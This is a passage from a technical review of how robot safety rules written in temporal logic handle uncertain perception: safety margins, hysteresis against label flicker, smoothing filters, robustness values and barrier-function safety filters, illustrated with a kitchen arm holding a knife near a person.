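Even this small saving may disappear over many readings. If each of the three position allowances is three standard deviations of a normally distributed error, the combined error exceeds 5.5 cm in the dangerous direction in about one reading in 740. A robot working at the edge of the permitted region for an hour would take 36,000 readings, and about 49 of them would exceed the margin. To keep the chance of even one such reading below 1%, the designer could use the union bound and limit the chance for each reading to 1% divided by 36,000. That requires a margin of about five standard deviations, or 9 cm. This is larger than the 8 cm from simple addition because the three allowances were not true worst cases.

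Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback Motion Planning for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, extend the shrinking method to unbounded random disturbances. Because no finite δ can cover these with certainty, they calculate a tube around the planned path that contains the entire real path with probability at least 1 − p, and shrink every region by the tube's width. An almost identical induction proves that if the plan satisfies the shrunken rule, the robot satisfies the original one with probability at least 1 − p.

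The tube covers the whole path at once, so its width doesn't depend on how finely the planner divides time. The two older methods tested needed larger margins with finer steps, because each extra step was another chance to fail. The tube also widens slowly as the permitted failure rate p falls, roughly as √log(1/p). Cutting p from one in a thousand to one in a million widens it by less than 42%.

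They tested the method on four simulated robots with p set to 0.001. The comparison includes a robot that follows a plan made without margins, and one that replans from its latest position at every step, also without margins. The table shows how often each satisfied its rule:

| Simulated robot | Plan without margins | Replanning without margins | Plan with margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point that accelerates in a plane | 0.2% | 21.8% | 100% |
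| Car | 2.6% | 22.4% | 100% |
| Aircraft moving in a vertical plane | 34.6% | 9.0% | 100% |
| Quadrotor | 50.0% | 77.6% | 100% |

Every plan in the first column of results would have satisfied its rule if followed exactly. But a planner that minimises effort tends to pass close to corners and stop just inside a goal, so a small push is enough to break the rule. Replanning helped in three cases, but it can't undo a collision.

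With margins, none of the 10,000 runs per robot failed, although the guarantee allowed about ten failures per robot, so the margins were probably somewhat larger than necessary. A four-legged robot also completed all 50 real runs of each of two navigation tasks. That is encouraging, but a robot with a 5% failure rate would still have about an 8% chance of completing 50 runs in a row.

### Counting the same error twice

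Designers can also add a margin by enlarging the objects. In their language for spatial rules, Pek and colleagues allow for uncertainty by replacing the space O that an object occupies with

O ⊕ E = {p + e : p is in O and e is in E},

where E is the set of possible errors. This operation, the Minkowski sum, places a copy of E at every point of the object. If E is a ball of radius 5 cm, the object grows by 5 cm in every direction, and its distance from anything outside the enlarged shape falls by 5 cm. Enlarging a person by 5 cm therefore has the same effect on "near" as raising the threshold by 5 cm. Doing both moves the boundary by 10 cm.

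This mistake is easy to make when different people write different parts of the software. Pek and colleagues let the vision system supply a larger shape directly, or let a program enlarge the shape afterwards. A programmer who receives a shape already enlarged by 5 cm can't tell that from the shape, and may well enlarge it again. A planner that shrinks every region by its own δ could then count the error a third time. The threshold may also include the error, as the protective separation distance does.

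Another drawback of enlarging objects is that it moves the boundary the same way in every rule, so enlarging the person makes the knife rule stricter but the cup rule looser. For "inside", enlarging the plate makes it harder for the plate to count as fully enclosed, while enlarging the cupboard makes it easier. A rule that forbids releasing the plate until it is inside therefore needs the plate enlarged, not the cupboard.

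It is safer for the vision system to pass on its best estimate of each shape and a separate figure for the possible error. The labelling function can then apply the margin once, in the direction each rule requires. A component that needs enlarged shapes for its own collision checks can use them without passing them on.

### When the margin leaves no way through

Suppose the person stands in the middle of a 3 m wide kitchen and "near" begins at 1 m, with no allowance for errors. If we again treat the knife as a point, the robot has a passage 50 cm wide between the forbidden disc and the wall. If it applies the 38 cm margin to both sides, the passage disappears.

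But the wall doesn't move, so only the tracking error and the error in the robot's own position affect the distance to it, and these add up to 3 cm. Margins of 38 cm on the person's side and 3 cm on the wall's side leave a passage of 9 cm. If two more layers of software each add the 5 cm error in the person's position again, the extra 10 cm closes the passage.

Better control can also leave more room for planning. Ma and colleagues note that if a robot carries out planned movements without correcting its course, errors build up and the tube may become so wide that no plan exists. Feedback keeps the tube narrow, but with some controllers it creates a circular problem, because the tube depends on the controller, the controller depends on the plan, and the plan depends on the tube. They guess a margin, make a plan and calculate the resulting tube, and repeat until the margin in the plan is at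 least as large as the tube.

Another option is to use a larger margin for later steps of a plan than for the next one. *Context-Triggered Robust MPC for Temporal Logic Specifications* describes a controller that plans several steps ahead, takes only the first step, and then plans again from its new position. Suppose bumps in the floor can push the robot up to 1 cm in each step, and these errors add up. The robot then keeps 1 cm of extra distance from an obstacle in the first step, 2 cm in the second and 10 cm in the tenth. In simulations, the controller could start from a significantly larger set of positions than an earlier method. But the robot also has to stay in its goal once it arrives, so it needs an action that keeps it inside whichever way the next bump pushes it. If the robot moves along a line, a goal less than 2 cm wide would be too narrow, because a bump can push it up to 1 cm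 in either direction.

In *Optimization-based Motion Planning and Runtime Monitoring for Robotic Agent*, Lin and Baras keep the regions at their original size. Their planner looks for a path that satisfies the original rule with the largest possible margin in both space and time. The resulting paths run through the middle of the goals and well away from obstacles, and the robot slows down inside each goal in case it is running early or late. While the robot moves, a monitor predicts the rest of its path and corrects the course if the predicted margin falls below a set level. In one simulation, the robot was on course to reach its last goal at the final permitted moment. This would still have satisfied the rule, but the monitor corrected the course because the time margin was zero.

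This approach keeps a narrow goal in the plan because the planner accepts whatever room is available. That room may be smaller than the robot's errors, so the plan alone doesn't guarantee success. The search also took more than two and a half hours for each of the two tasks, which is too slow for a kitchen where a person is moving around.

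## How is a label kept from flickering, and what does that cost?

Adding a margin to a boundary doesn't stop the label from flickering, because measurements still vary around the new boundary. Suppose "near" begins at 1 m, a person stands exactly 1 m from the gripper, and each camera reading is equally likely to put them slightly inside or slightly outside. Successive readings then fall on opposite sides of the boundary half the time, so at ten readings a second the label changes about five times a second even though the person is standing still. If "near" begins at 1.38 m instead, the same flicker occurs when the person stands at 1.38 m.

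### What one wrong reading does to a rule

In an LTL formula, a label that was true for a tenth of a second counts the same as one that was true for a minute, so a brief error can permanently change the result of some formulas.

| Formula | One reading wrongly true | One reading wrongly false |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬near | counts as a violation for good | hides a real approach until the next reading |
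| F closed(fridge) | counts as success for good, even if the door is open | delays success by one reading |
| ¬released U inside | lets the robot release the plate in mid-air | delays the release by one reading |
| X near | gives the wrong verdict | gives the wrong verdict |

The third row is the placement rule from Huang and colleagues. A single false "inside" reading satisfies the rule, so the robot may open its fingers later even if every reading after that correctly shows the plate outside the cabinet.

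Even rare errors matter at 36,000 readings an hour. If a person stands 1.3 m from the knife and one reading in 10,000 puts them within the 1 m threshold, a monitor for the knife rule would report three or four false violations an hour.

Planners are fragile for a similar reason. *SkillWrapper* (2025), in which a vision-language model judges predicates from a robot's camera images, notes that flipping a single truth value can make symbolic planning fail. For one of its robots, the model had to judge 11 atomic propositions. If each judgement were right 99% of the time and the errors were independent, about one scene in ten would contain at least one mistake. With the 1,300 propositions of a kitchen with twenty objects, even 99.9% accuracy would leave at least one mistake in 73% of scenes.

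### Two thresholds instead of one

Electrical engineers have long used hysteresis to handle fluctuating signals, switching on at one threshold and off at another. *From the real-world to its qualitative representation* (Steinbauer, Weber and Wotawa, 2005) applied the idea to predicates for soccer robots. One of these, inReach, is true of anything less than 1.2 m from the robot. The goalkeeper has one plan for staying in the goal while the ball is out of reach and another for going to grab the ball while it is in reach. The software aborts a plan as soon as one of its conditions fails.

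If the ball stops near the 1.2 m boundary, noise makes inReach alternate between true and false. The goalkeeper sets off, turns back and sets off again, without ever reaching the ball. Better sensors wouldn't entirely solve this. Steinbauer and colleagues point out that an opponent could tap the ball a centimetre past the boundary. Even a robot with perfect vision would then abandon a plan that could still have worked.

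Their rule has a threshold t and a hysteresis size h, and it uses the label's present value:

- A false label turns true when the measured distance falls below t − h.
- A true label stays true as long as the measured distance is below t + h.

With t at 1.2 m and h at 10 cm, the ball comes into reach at 1.1 m and goes out of reach at 1.3 m. Between those distances, the label keeps its previous value. Because distant objects are usually harder to measure, the researchers often set h as a percentage of t instead of a fixed length.

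### What the soccer robots measured

They tested the rule on real robots whose vision relied on colour. In the first test, a robot stood still 4.8 m from a yellow goal and measured the distance for 30 seconds at different times of day. The noise was worst at 17:00, when it was getting dark. In the second test, the robot stood 4 m from the goal and turned once on the spot. The distance to the goal stayed the same throughout each test, so any change after the first label was an error.

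| Test | Readings | Standard deviation | Range of readings | Changes with h = 0 | h = standard deviation | h = a third of the range | h = half the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still at 17:00 | 735 | 385 mm | 1,403 mm | 61 | 17 | 11 | 0 |
| Turning on the spot | 329 | 485 mm | 1,937 mm | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Without hysteresis, the stationary robot's label changed about twice a second. Setting h to one standard deviation removed almost three quarters of those changes. The zero in the last column was guaranteed, because when h is half the range, the two thresholds are as far apart as the highest and lowest readings, and no set of readings can cross both. Steinbauer and colleagues also chose h from the same readings they tested it on, which a robot can't do in advance.

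A band that wide also delays changes in the label. At 17:00 the band was 1.4 m from edge to edge, so a ball that had just come into reach could roll away by more than a metre before the label changed. And since every predicate starts out false in their system, a count of zero means that the label stayed false throughout, as it would have if it had been stuck.

Turning on the spot produced only four changes because much of the error was systematic. The camera's imperfect calibration made objects behind the robot look closer than objects in front, and the software that tracked the goal drifted as the robot turned. Hysteresis did little to prevent changes caused by these slow errors until the band was wide enough to cover all of them. The one remaining change is unavoidable if the label starts false and should be true.

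Hysteresis also doesn't correct readings that are wrong on average. In the first test, the goal was 4.8 m away, but the mean reading was 5.2 m. With a threshold of 5 m, the goal should count as within range, but a label that started false could stay false without flickering.

In a third test, the robot drove straight at a ball 4 m away. The measured distance should have fallen steadily, but it sometimes rose, by 51 mm on average, and inReach changed three times when it shouldn't have. The standard deviation of those rises was 8.8 mm, and setting h to one standard deviation removed all three errors. That was partly luck, because the resulting 17.6 mm band is narrower than the average rise, so one bad reading on another run could have jumped across it.

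Steinbauer and colleagues say they have no general method for choosing h, because the right size depends on the light and on how fast the robot has to react. They used the same h for a predicate in every plan, but suspected that different situations called for different sizes. They hadn't measured whether hysteresis helped the robots carry out their plans, and proposed comparing goals scored in simulated games with and without it. They also warn that combining many such predicates can give the same labels to two quite different scenes, one with every distance near the top of its band and the other with every distance near the bottom.

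They describe an earlier design for soccer robots that leaves the labels as they are and changes the plans instead. A plan may need fewer conditions to continue than to start. For example, a goalkeeper could require the ball to be in reach before setting off, but not while running. This keeps the robot from dithering, but it only suits conditions that can safely lapse. A robot moving a knife, for instance, should keep checking for people.

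### Where to put the band for a hazard

Symmetric hysteresis makes "near" turn on too late in the knife rule. With t at 1 m and h at 20 cm, it turns on only when the person is 80 cm away. Someone approaching at 1.6 m/s covers the extra 20 cm in 0.125 s, during which the arm behaves as if nobody were there. On the earlier figures, an arm moving at 0.5 m/s needs a protective separation distance of about 93 cm, so 80 cm is too close, although the original 1 m threshold was sufficient.

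Switching "near" on at 1 m and off at 1.4 m fixes this. The band is still 40 cm wide, so it suppresses flicker just as well, but the label is never late. This is the same soccer rule with t set to 1.2 m.

The band protects well against noise. Suppose a person stands at 1.2 m and the readings have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 cm. Each edge of the band is then four standard deviations away, so at ten readings a second the label would go on and off again about once every hour and three quarters. If the person stood exactly on a single threshold instead, the label would change five times a second.

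Keeping the label steady also keeps the arm restricted for longer. If someone comes within 1 m of the knife and then steps back to 1.2 m to read a recipe, they remain "near" for as long as they stand there. Once a person in the middle of the 12 m² kitchen is labelled "near", the area closed to the knife grows from 3.1 to 6.2 m², about half the floor, and stays that size until the knife and the person are 1.4 m apart.

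When a label permits an action, the band should sit inside the threshold. If the arm may release a cup only within 10 cm of a person's hand, the label should turn on at, say, 6 cm and off at 10 cm. Putting the band outside the threshold, as for the knife, would let the arm drop the cup 14 cm from the hand.

### Hold times and majority votes

A programmer can also steady a label with a minimum hold, which keeps "near" true for, say, one second after the last reading that put the person inside the threshold. The label still turns on at once, and a person whom the camera loses for half a second stays labeled near. A hold also limits how often the label can switch, however bad the noise is, which hysteresis can't do if the errors exceed the band's width. But a single false "near" lasts a full second. Thirty-six such errors an hour would stop the arm from using the knife for up to 36 seconds,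 which a kitchen could probably tolerate.

The opposite kind of delay requires several positive readings in a row before the label turns on. If "near" needs five, taken at ten a second, it turns on 0.4 s after the first, by which time someone walking at 1.6 m/s has moved 64 cm. This delay would be a poor choice for a hazard but sensible for "inside" in the plate rule, where waiting half a second before letting go does no harm.

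A majority vote treats both values alike. If each reading is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of the last five is wrong only about 0.12% of the time. *Robust Computer-Vision based Construction Site Detection for Assistive-Technology Applications* (2025) uses a much longer window of 50 video frames, and reports that it removed isolated mistakes due to blur, poor light or obstructions. Longer windows improved accuracy little and made the system slower to respond. Fifty frames may suit a construction site because it stays in place. But a hand can cross a forbidden strip within two readings, and a vote over five readings would discard those two as noise.

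Voting also does little when errors come in runs. If a cupboard door hides the person for two seconds, twenty readings in a row may be wrong, and any vote that covers only those readings will give the wrong label.

### Finding the most plausible history

Sridhar (2010), in *Unsupervised Learning of Event and Object Classes from Video*, used a statistical model to smooth the relations between vehicles that service aircraft at an airport. The software drew a box around each vehicle in every video frame, but the boxes jittered, so a simple test of whether two boxes overlapped kept flipping when a trolley stood next to a loader.

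Sridhar replaced that test with a measure of separation:

δ = (d₂ − d₁) / (diagonal of the smaller box)

Here d₂ is the diameter of the smallest circle that bridges the gap between the boxes, and d₁ is the diameter of the largest circle that fits in their overlap. Only one can be positive, so δ resembles a signed distance scaled by size. If the smaller box has a diagonal of 5 m, a gap of 1 m gives δ = 0.2, and an overlap whose largest circle is 1 m across gives δ = −0.2.

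The model has three relations, which are coarser than the eight of RCC-8: the boxes are apart, they partly overlap, or one is part of the other. It is a hidden Markov model, so it treats the true relation as hidden and each measured δ as a noisy clue to it. Sridhar used hand labels for some of the video to estimate how likely each δ is under each relation and how often one relation follows another. The model rules out jumps from "apart" straight to "part of", because moving objects have to overlap partly on the way. The Viterbi algorithm then finds the most likely sequence of relations for the whole recording.

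A case with only two labels, "near" and "not near", shows how this removes flicker. Suppose the label changes between readings 1% of the time, and a typical reading is ten times more likely under the correct label than under the wrong one. Someone has been "not near" for a while, one reading suggests "near", and the following readings suggest "not near" again. Labeling the odd reading "near" requires two changes, which make that sequence of labels (99)² ≈ 9,800 times less likely than one with no changes. The reading itself favors that sequence by a factor of only 10, so the label stays "not near". Three odd readings in a row raise the factor to 1,000, which is still too small. Four raise it to 10,000, and the label changes to "near" for those readings. A reading far from the boundary would have more influence than one close to it, whereas a majority vote weights them equally.

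Sridhar trained the model on 27 short stretches of video in which a relation changed and tested it on 14 others, repeating this over ten random splits. The model produced exactly the right order of relations in 85.7% of the test stretches, compared with 42.8% for the plain overlap test. Where the order was right, its periods overlapped those in the hand-made labels by 68.1% on average, compared with 33.4% for the overlap test. The model was therefore much better at identifying the sequence of relations than their timing, which the knife rule depends on.

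Sridhar, Cohn and Hogg (2010), in *Discovering an Event Taxonomy from Video using Qualitative Spatio-temporal Graphs*, measured how much flicker had reduced detection. Their program searched about 12 hours of airport video for recurring patterns of relations, without any prior description of the events. It found 73% of the unloading operations with the model and 51% without it. For the passenger bridge attaching and detaching, the figures were 83.3% and 66%, and for the vehicle that attaches to the plane to move it, they were 100% and 83.3%. Flicker hurts this sort of search because it breaks one long episode into several short ones, so two identical operations no longer look alike.

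The Viterbi search relies on later frames to decide whether an odd reading was a blip, but a shield running live doesn't have those frames yet. A live version can use only the frames seen so far, much like the probability updates that Migimatsu and colleagues used for connectors. In the example above, it would switch to "near" at the second odd reading and sometimes have to switch back.

### Grasp, release and "don't know"

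Robotics papers seldom seem to report how often their labels flicker. *Trustworthy Visual Predicates for Robust Manipulation Understanding under Degradation* (Ziaeetabar, 2026) comes closest. It studies videos of people handling objects, and compares the predicates computed from clear footage with those from the same footage degraded by blur, obstructions, poor light, missing frames and detection errors. One of its measures is how consistent each label is over time. Predicates about position were fairly robust, while grasp and release were among the more fragile. Accuracy at recognising what people were doing fell from 0.89 to 0.58 with degraded predicates.

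The predicate "release" is true when the hand was touching the object in the previous frame and is not touching it now. If the software misses the contact for a single frame, it records a release that never happened. Any predicate defined by a change has this problem, because each flicker of the underlying label counts as a change.

Ziaeetabar gives each label a confidence score instead of smoothing the labels. The score depends partly on the share of nearby frames with the same label, so a lone "no contact" among four frames of contact scores 1/5. It also depends on how far the measurement is from the threshold. If full confidence requires a 20 cm margin, a person 5 cm from the boundary of "near" scores 0.25. When the evidence is too poor, the label becomes "unknown". Under moderate degradation, ignoring the confidence scores reduced recognition accuracy from 0.74 to 0.64.

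*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty* (2025) makes a similar three-way division by probability. With a cut-off of 0.9, a predicate is certainly true above 0.9, certainly false below 0.1 and uncertain in between. The robot can act to resolve the uncertainty, for example by gently moving an object that blocks its view. This method identifies doubtful cases, and a robot that can take a second look at them should. But it doesn't remove flicker by itself. A shield still has to choose a response while the label is uncertain, and for the knife rule it should treat the person as near. The restriction then applies whenever the probability is above 0.1, so it will still flicker if the estimate wobbles around that value.

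### What a shield has to remember

With hysteresis, a label depends on earlier states as well as the current one. It therefore doesn't fit the usual definition of a predicate about particular objects, which *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) gives as a Boolean function of the physical state. If "near" turns on at 1 m and off at 1.4 m, a person at 1.2 m is near if they have just stepped back and not near if they have just walked in, although every pose and speed may be the same.

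The labelling function therefore needs another input, a bit m that stores the label's last value:

L: X × {0, 1} → 2^AP

At each reading, the program sets m to 1 if the distance is below 1 m, sets it to 0 if the distance is 1.4 m or more, and otherwise leaves m unchanged. A rule still forbids a definite set of trajectories, provided the starting value of m is fixed. For a hazard, m should start at 1, so that a person 1.2 m away when the arm is switched on counts as near. The soccer robots started every label at false, which would be wrong here.

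A shield that predicts the effects of actions must track the same bit. Suppose its model has a single threshold at 1 m. The person steps back to 1.2 m, the model predicts "not near", and the shield lets the arm pick up the knife. But the real label is still true, so the arm breaks the rule. The model can also leave the arm stuck. To pick up the knife, the arm may first move its gripper 1.05 m from the person, where the model predicts the label will clear, and then wait there indefinitely because the real label stays true.

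Each label with hysteresis can double the number of states in the model, so ten could multiply it by 1,024. The real increase is often much smaller. For example, if the model divides distances up to 3 m into 30 steps of 10 cm, the label can be either true or false only in the four steps between 1 and 1.4 m, which makes 34 states instead of 30. Other methods have to store more information. The table assumes ten readings a second, a person approaching at 1.6 m/s and a threshold of 1 m.

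| Method | Delay before "near" turns on | Distance walked meanwhile | What the model must remember |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hysteresis, on at 0.8 m and off at 1.2 m | 0.125 s | 20 cm | one bit |
| Hysteresis, on at 1 m and off at 1.4 m | none | none | one bit |
| Hold for 1 s | none | none | a counter from 0 to 10 |
| Majority of 5 readings | 0.2 s | 32 cm | the last 4 readings (16 combinations) |
| Majority of 50 readings | 2.5 s | 4 m | the last 49 readings (about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ combinations) |
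| Live hidden Markov model, with the figures above | 0.1 s | 16 cm | a probability |

A vote needs so much memory because the model has to track which reading will drop out of the window next. The error budget for the margin should also include the delays. On the earlier figures, with the gap closing at 2 m/s, a majority vote over five readings would add 40 cm to a budget of 38 cm.

A designer can avoid hidden memory by writing the band into the rule. Let within_1m and within_1.4m be two ordinary predicates, each with a single threshold. Then

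G(within_1m → (¬within_1.4m R ¬holding(knife)))

requires that once the person has been within 1 m, the arm must not hold a knife up to and including the first reading that puts them 1.4 m or more away. This matches the hysteresis label except that the ban lasts one reading longer. Both predicates may flicker, but a flicker at 1.4 m can only end the ban, and it takes a reading below 1 m to start it again. The software that builds a shield from a formula adds the extra memory automatically, so nobody has to remember to put the bit into the model. The formula is harder to read than the original knife rule, but anyone who checks it can see both distances.

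## Does a graded measure remove the need for a sharp boundary?

If "near" means within 1 m, a person 1.01 m from the knife gets the same label as one 4 m away, and a different label from one at 0.99 m. One remedy is to carry a number through the whole formula instead of converting measurements into true or false. This helps a robot act earlier and more smoothly, but someone still has to decide which distance gets the value zero, which amounts to choosing a threshold.

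### Robustness values

Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, proposed giving temporal-logic formulas many possible values instead of two. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, is the usual reference for doing this in signal temporal logic (STL), whose atomic statements are inequalities over measured signals. The result is a robustness value, written ρ. Its sign shows whether a formula holds, and its size shows by how much. For closeTo, Pek and colleagues use the threshold minus the signed distance, so a gap of 80 cm with a threshold of 1 m scores 0.2. Five rules extend the values to whole formulas:

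- "Not" reverses the sign: ρ(¬a) = −ρ(a).
- "And" takes the smaller value: ρ(a ∧ b) = min(ρ(a), ρ(b)).
- "Or" takes the larger value: ρ(a ∨ b) = max(ρ(a), ρ(b)).
- "Always" takes the smallest value over time.
- "Eventually" takes the largest value over time.

The knife rule can be written as G(¬near ∨ ¬holding), with negation applied only to atoms. Suppose the threshold for "near" is 1 m and the threshold for "holding" is a grip force of 5 N. A person walks towards the robot's arm while it puts the knife down, and the robot takes three readings half a second apart.

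| Reading | Distance | Grip force | ¬near (distance − 1) | ¬holding (5 − force) | "Or" (the larger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 m | 20 N | 0.5 | −15 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 m | 20 N | 0.2 | −15 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.9 m | 2 N | −0.1 | 3 | 3 |

"Always" takes the smallest number in the last column, so the rule holds with a value of 0.2. If the arm had kept its 20 N grip, the last row would give −0.1, and the rule would be violated by 10 cm. For the formula F near, the values are −0.5, −0.2 and 0.1. F takes the largest, so the formula holds by 10 cm.

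Readings 1 and 2 have the same label, {h}, so a monitor that receives only labels can give no warning of what follows. The robustness value falls from 0.5 to 0.2 between them, and at that rate it will reach zero a third of a second after reading 2. The value also shows which corrections would help. At reading 2, moving the gripper 10 cm away from the person raises it by 0.1, while loosening the grip from 20 to 15 N has no effect on it.

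The warning comes from comparing two readings, because a single value of 0.2 is the same whether the person is walking towards the knife or away from it. *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates* (2022), which is mainly about traffic rules, therefore requires robustness to increase with the probability of satisfying the predicate. Such a measure seems closer to what a safety engineer needs, but it depends on a model of how the robot and everyone around it will move.

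### Zero is still a threshold

Raising the threshold for "near" from 1 to 1.3 m lowers every value for ¬near by 0.3. Reading 2 then scores −0.1, so the same movement now breaks the rule.

A value of exactly zero is also a problem. The standard theorem, as *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) gives it, doesn't cover zero; it covers only positive values, where the formula holds, and negative values, where it doesn't. Pek and colleagues count zero as satisfied. Negation reverses the sign, which leaves zero unchanged, so under their rule a person exactly 1 m away satisfies both "near" and "not near". A sensor that rounds to whole centimetres will produce such cases. So will objects at rest, like the sugar cube on the bottom of the mug, which scored exactly zero for full enclosure and would count as both inside and not inside.

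Pek and colleagues' planner also uses true-or-false labels. It replaces each spatial relation with a symbol that is true once the relation's value reaches zero, then searches for a sequence of symbols that satisfies the formula. The robot then uses the numbers to help carry out each step.

### Metres against newtons

In the table, "or" and "always" both compare metres with newtons. For example, "always" treats 0.2 m as less than 3 N. With distances in centimetres, the last column becomes 50, 20 and 3, so the smallest value moves from reading 2 to reading 3. The movement is the same, but the way to improve its score is now to loosen the grip further instead of keeping the knife further away. This happens whenever a metre counts for more than 15 N. Rescaling doesn't change any signs, so the verdict stays the same, but a planner that ranks movements by their robustness could choose a different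 movement.

Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic*, note that standard STL robustness has this problem and suggest dividing each quantity by its known operating range. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) gives an example in which a robot's position, from 0 to 10, must exceed 5 and its battery level, from 0 to 100, must exceed 30. At position 6, the standard score for meeting both conditions is 1 whether the battery is at 31 or at 100. After division by the ranges, the score falls from 0.1 with a full battery to 0.01 at a level of 31.

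The choice of range matters, though. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) describes a requirement on speed and engine revolutions with a robustness of 45. Dividing this by a single range that covers both quantities gives 45/2,100, or about 0.02, which makes the requirement seem close to being violated even though the speed is far from violating it. The paper avoids this by deriving a suitable range for each formula from its parts.

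Separate ranges don't settle which of the kitchen arm's readings is the closest call. If distances run up to 4 m and the gripper can squeeze with up to 40 N, reading 2 scores 0.05 and reading 3 scores 0.075. If a stronger gripper can reach 100 N, reading 3 scores 0.03 and becomes the closest call, even though the movements and the squeezing force are the same.

The same difficulty arises inside Pek and colleagues' language. Their orientation test uses 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two directions, which has no units. A tolerance of 0.06 allows about 20° of tilt, so a perfectly upright cup scores the full 0.06. If a rule required the cup to be both upright and far enough from a laptop, with distances in metres, the perfectly upright cup's orientation would look like the weak point whenever the cup was more than 6 cm beyond the required distance.

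### Barrier functions for "above" and "around"

A safety filter uses a graded measure to control the robot directly. It needs a barrier function h, which is positive in the permitted region, zero on its boundary and negative beyond. For "never near", h can be the distance minus 1 m, which is the robustness value of ¬near. *CSF* (2026), a filter for programs that generate motion, likewise defines the barrier function of each safety concept as its margin. The filter then requires

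ḣ ≥ −α(h),

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Suppose α(h) = 2h per second and the person stands still. The arm may approach at 0.4 m/s when it is 20 cm from the boundary and at 0.1 m/s when it is 5 cm away, and it has to stop at the boundary. Among the commands that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the operator or planner asked for. A shield that sees only labels can't slow the arm gradually in this way.

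In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built such a filter for relations like "above", "under" and "around". A language model receives the names of the held object and each object in the scene, and picks out dangerous combinations, such as a cup of water above a laptop. To represent "above", the program copies the laptop's measured points, moves the copies up beyond the robot's reach, and fits a smooth, box-like shape called a superquadric around both sets. People steered the arm by hand in eight combinations of scene and held object, five times each. The table shows the average share of time in violation for five of these combinations.

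| Scene | In the gripper | No filter | Filter for collisions only | Filter with relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | dry sponge | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Books | cup of water | 70% | 65% | 0% |
| Laptop and books | cup of water | 59% | 42% | 0% |
| Laptop and books | lit candle | 65% | 51% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | knife | 49% | 31% | 0% |

These are good results for the control method. But the last column measures the filter against the regions it was enforcing, so it can't show whether those regions were the right size. A cup just to one side of the laptop is outside the region above the laptop, but tilting the cup would still soak the keyboard.

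The list of dangerous relations also affects what the filter prevents. On a test set of more than 50 constraints, GPT-4o found 99% of the correct ones when asked about them one at a time, but only 60% of the constraints it proposed were correct. For safety, missing a constraint is worse than adding an unnecessary one, which only takes up room. Brunke and colleagues also expressed "caution" as a number. In one demonstration, they changed α(h) from h² to h²/4, which cuts the permitted speed of approach to a quarter.

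A barrier function can have its zero in the right place and still work badly. For one kind of superquadric with a half-width of 10 cm, the function along one axis is h = (x/10)¹⁰ − 1, where x is the distance from the centre in centimetres. h is 1.6 at 1 cm outside the surface, 1,023 at 10 cm, and over a million at 30 cm. In *SQ-CBF*, Zhao, Brunke and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded movements using functions of this kind between pairs of shapes. The values ranged from about 10⁵ to 10¹⁷, and the filter's calculation had no solution 27% of the time in one experiment and 52% in another. With signed distance as the barrier function, the calculation always had a solution, and the robot completed all 20 trials without a collision. These tests were about collisions, but a measure of "above" should also have meaningful values away from the boundary, preferably distances.

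*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, a filter for mobile robots that does use distance. A vision-language model identifies safe and unsafe regions in the camera image using the predicates ON, NEAR, AROUND and BETWEEN. CORE turns these regions into a floor map, and its barrier function, h, is the distance to the edge of the safe area. CORE failed seven times in 90 runs (60 simulated and 30 on a four-legged robot). Every failure came from a wrong constraint or a badly placed region, and none came from the barrier function.

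Several thresholds determine where those regions lie. AROUND enlarges an object's outline in the image with a 50-pixel kernel, or about 25 pixels on each side. With the simulated camera's focal length, that is roughly 27 cm for a person 3 m away and 64 cm for a person 7 m away. With the real robot's camera, it is about 14 cm and 32 cm. The distance that counts as "around" someone therefore depends on the lens and on where the robot was when it took the picture. NEAR covers only the object's own pixels, as ON does, so it adds no distance. A 20 cm square of floor then counts as safe if at least half of the observations in it were safe, so the robot may enter a square that looked dangerous 40% of the time.

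Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*, replace fitted shapes with a smooth field. Their program fills the space above a laptop with points, blurs them into a density, and compares the density ρ(x) at each place with a reference level ρ_ref:

Γ(x) = 1 + ln(ρ_ref / ρ(x)) / κ

Here ρ is a density, not a robustness value. The boundary is where Γ equals 1, and the reference level is a fraction β of the median density of the hazard points. Lowering β enlarges the forbidden region, while κ changes how steeply Γ rises outside it. The filter checks the corners, face centres and middle of a box around the held object, whereas Brunke and colleagues' constraints apply to the gripper's position.

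In simulation, the arm completed three hazardous tasks without a violation in 80%, 60% and 58% of runs, compared with 0%, 10% and 0% for ordinary obstacle avoidance. A real arm carried a cup past a laptop safely in five runs out of five and a dripping steak in four out of five. Obstacle avoidance succeeded in one run out of five for each object. The field handles irregular shapes well, but β is still a threshold, and it is harder to interpret than a distance in centimetres.

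### Degrees of truth

Fuzzy logic, which grew out of Lotfi Zadeh's work in the 1960s, gives a statement a degree of truth from 0 to 1. In its most common form, "and" takes the smaller degree, "or" takes the larger, and "not" subtracts the degree from 1. Degrees of truth suit the way people use "near". The mean ratings from the experiment with the X and the O, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, give "near" a degree of 0.88 at one step, 0.55 at two and 0.35 at three, without setting a distance where nearness stops.

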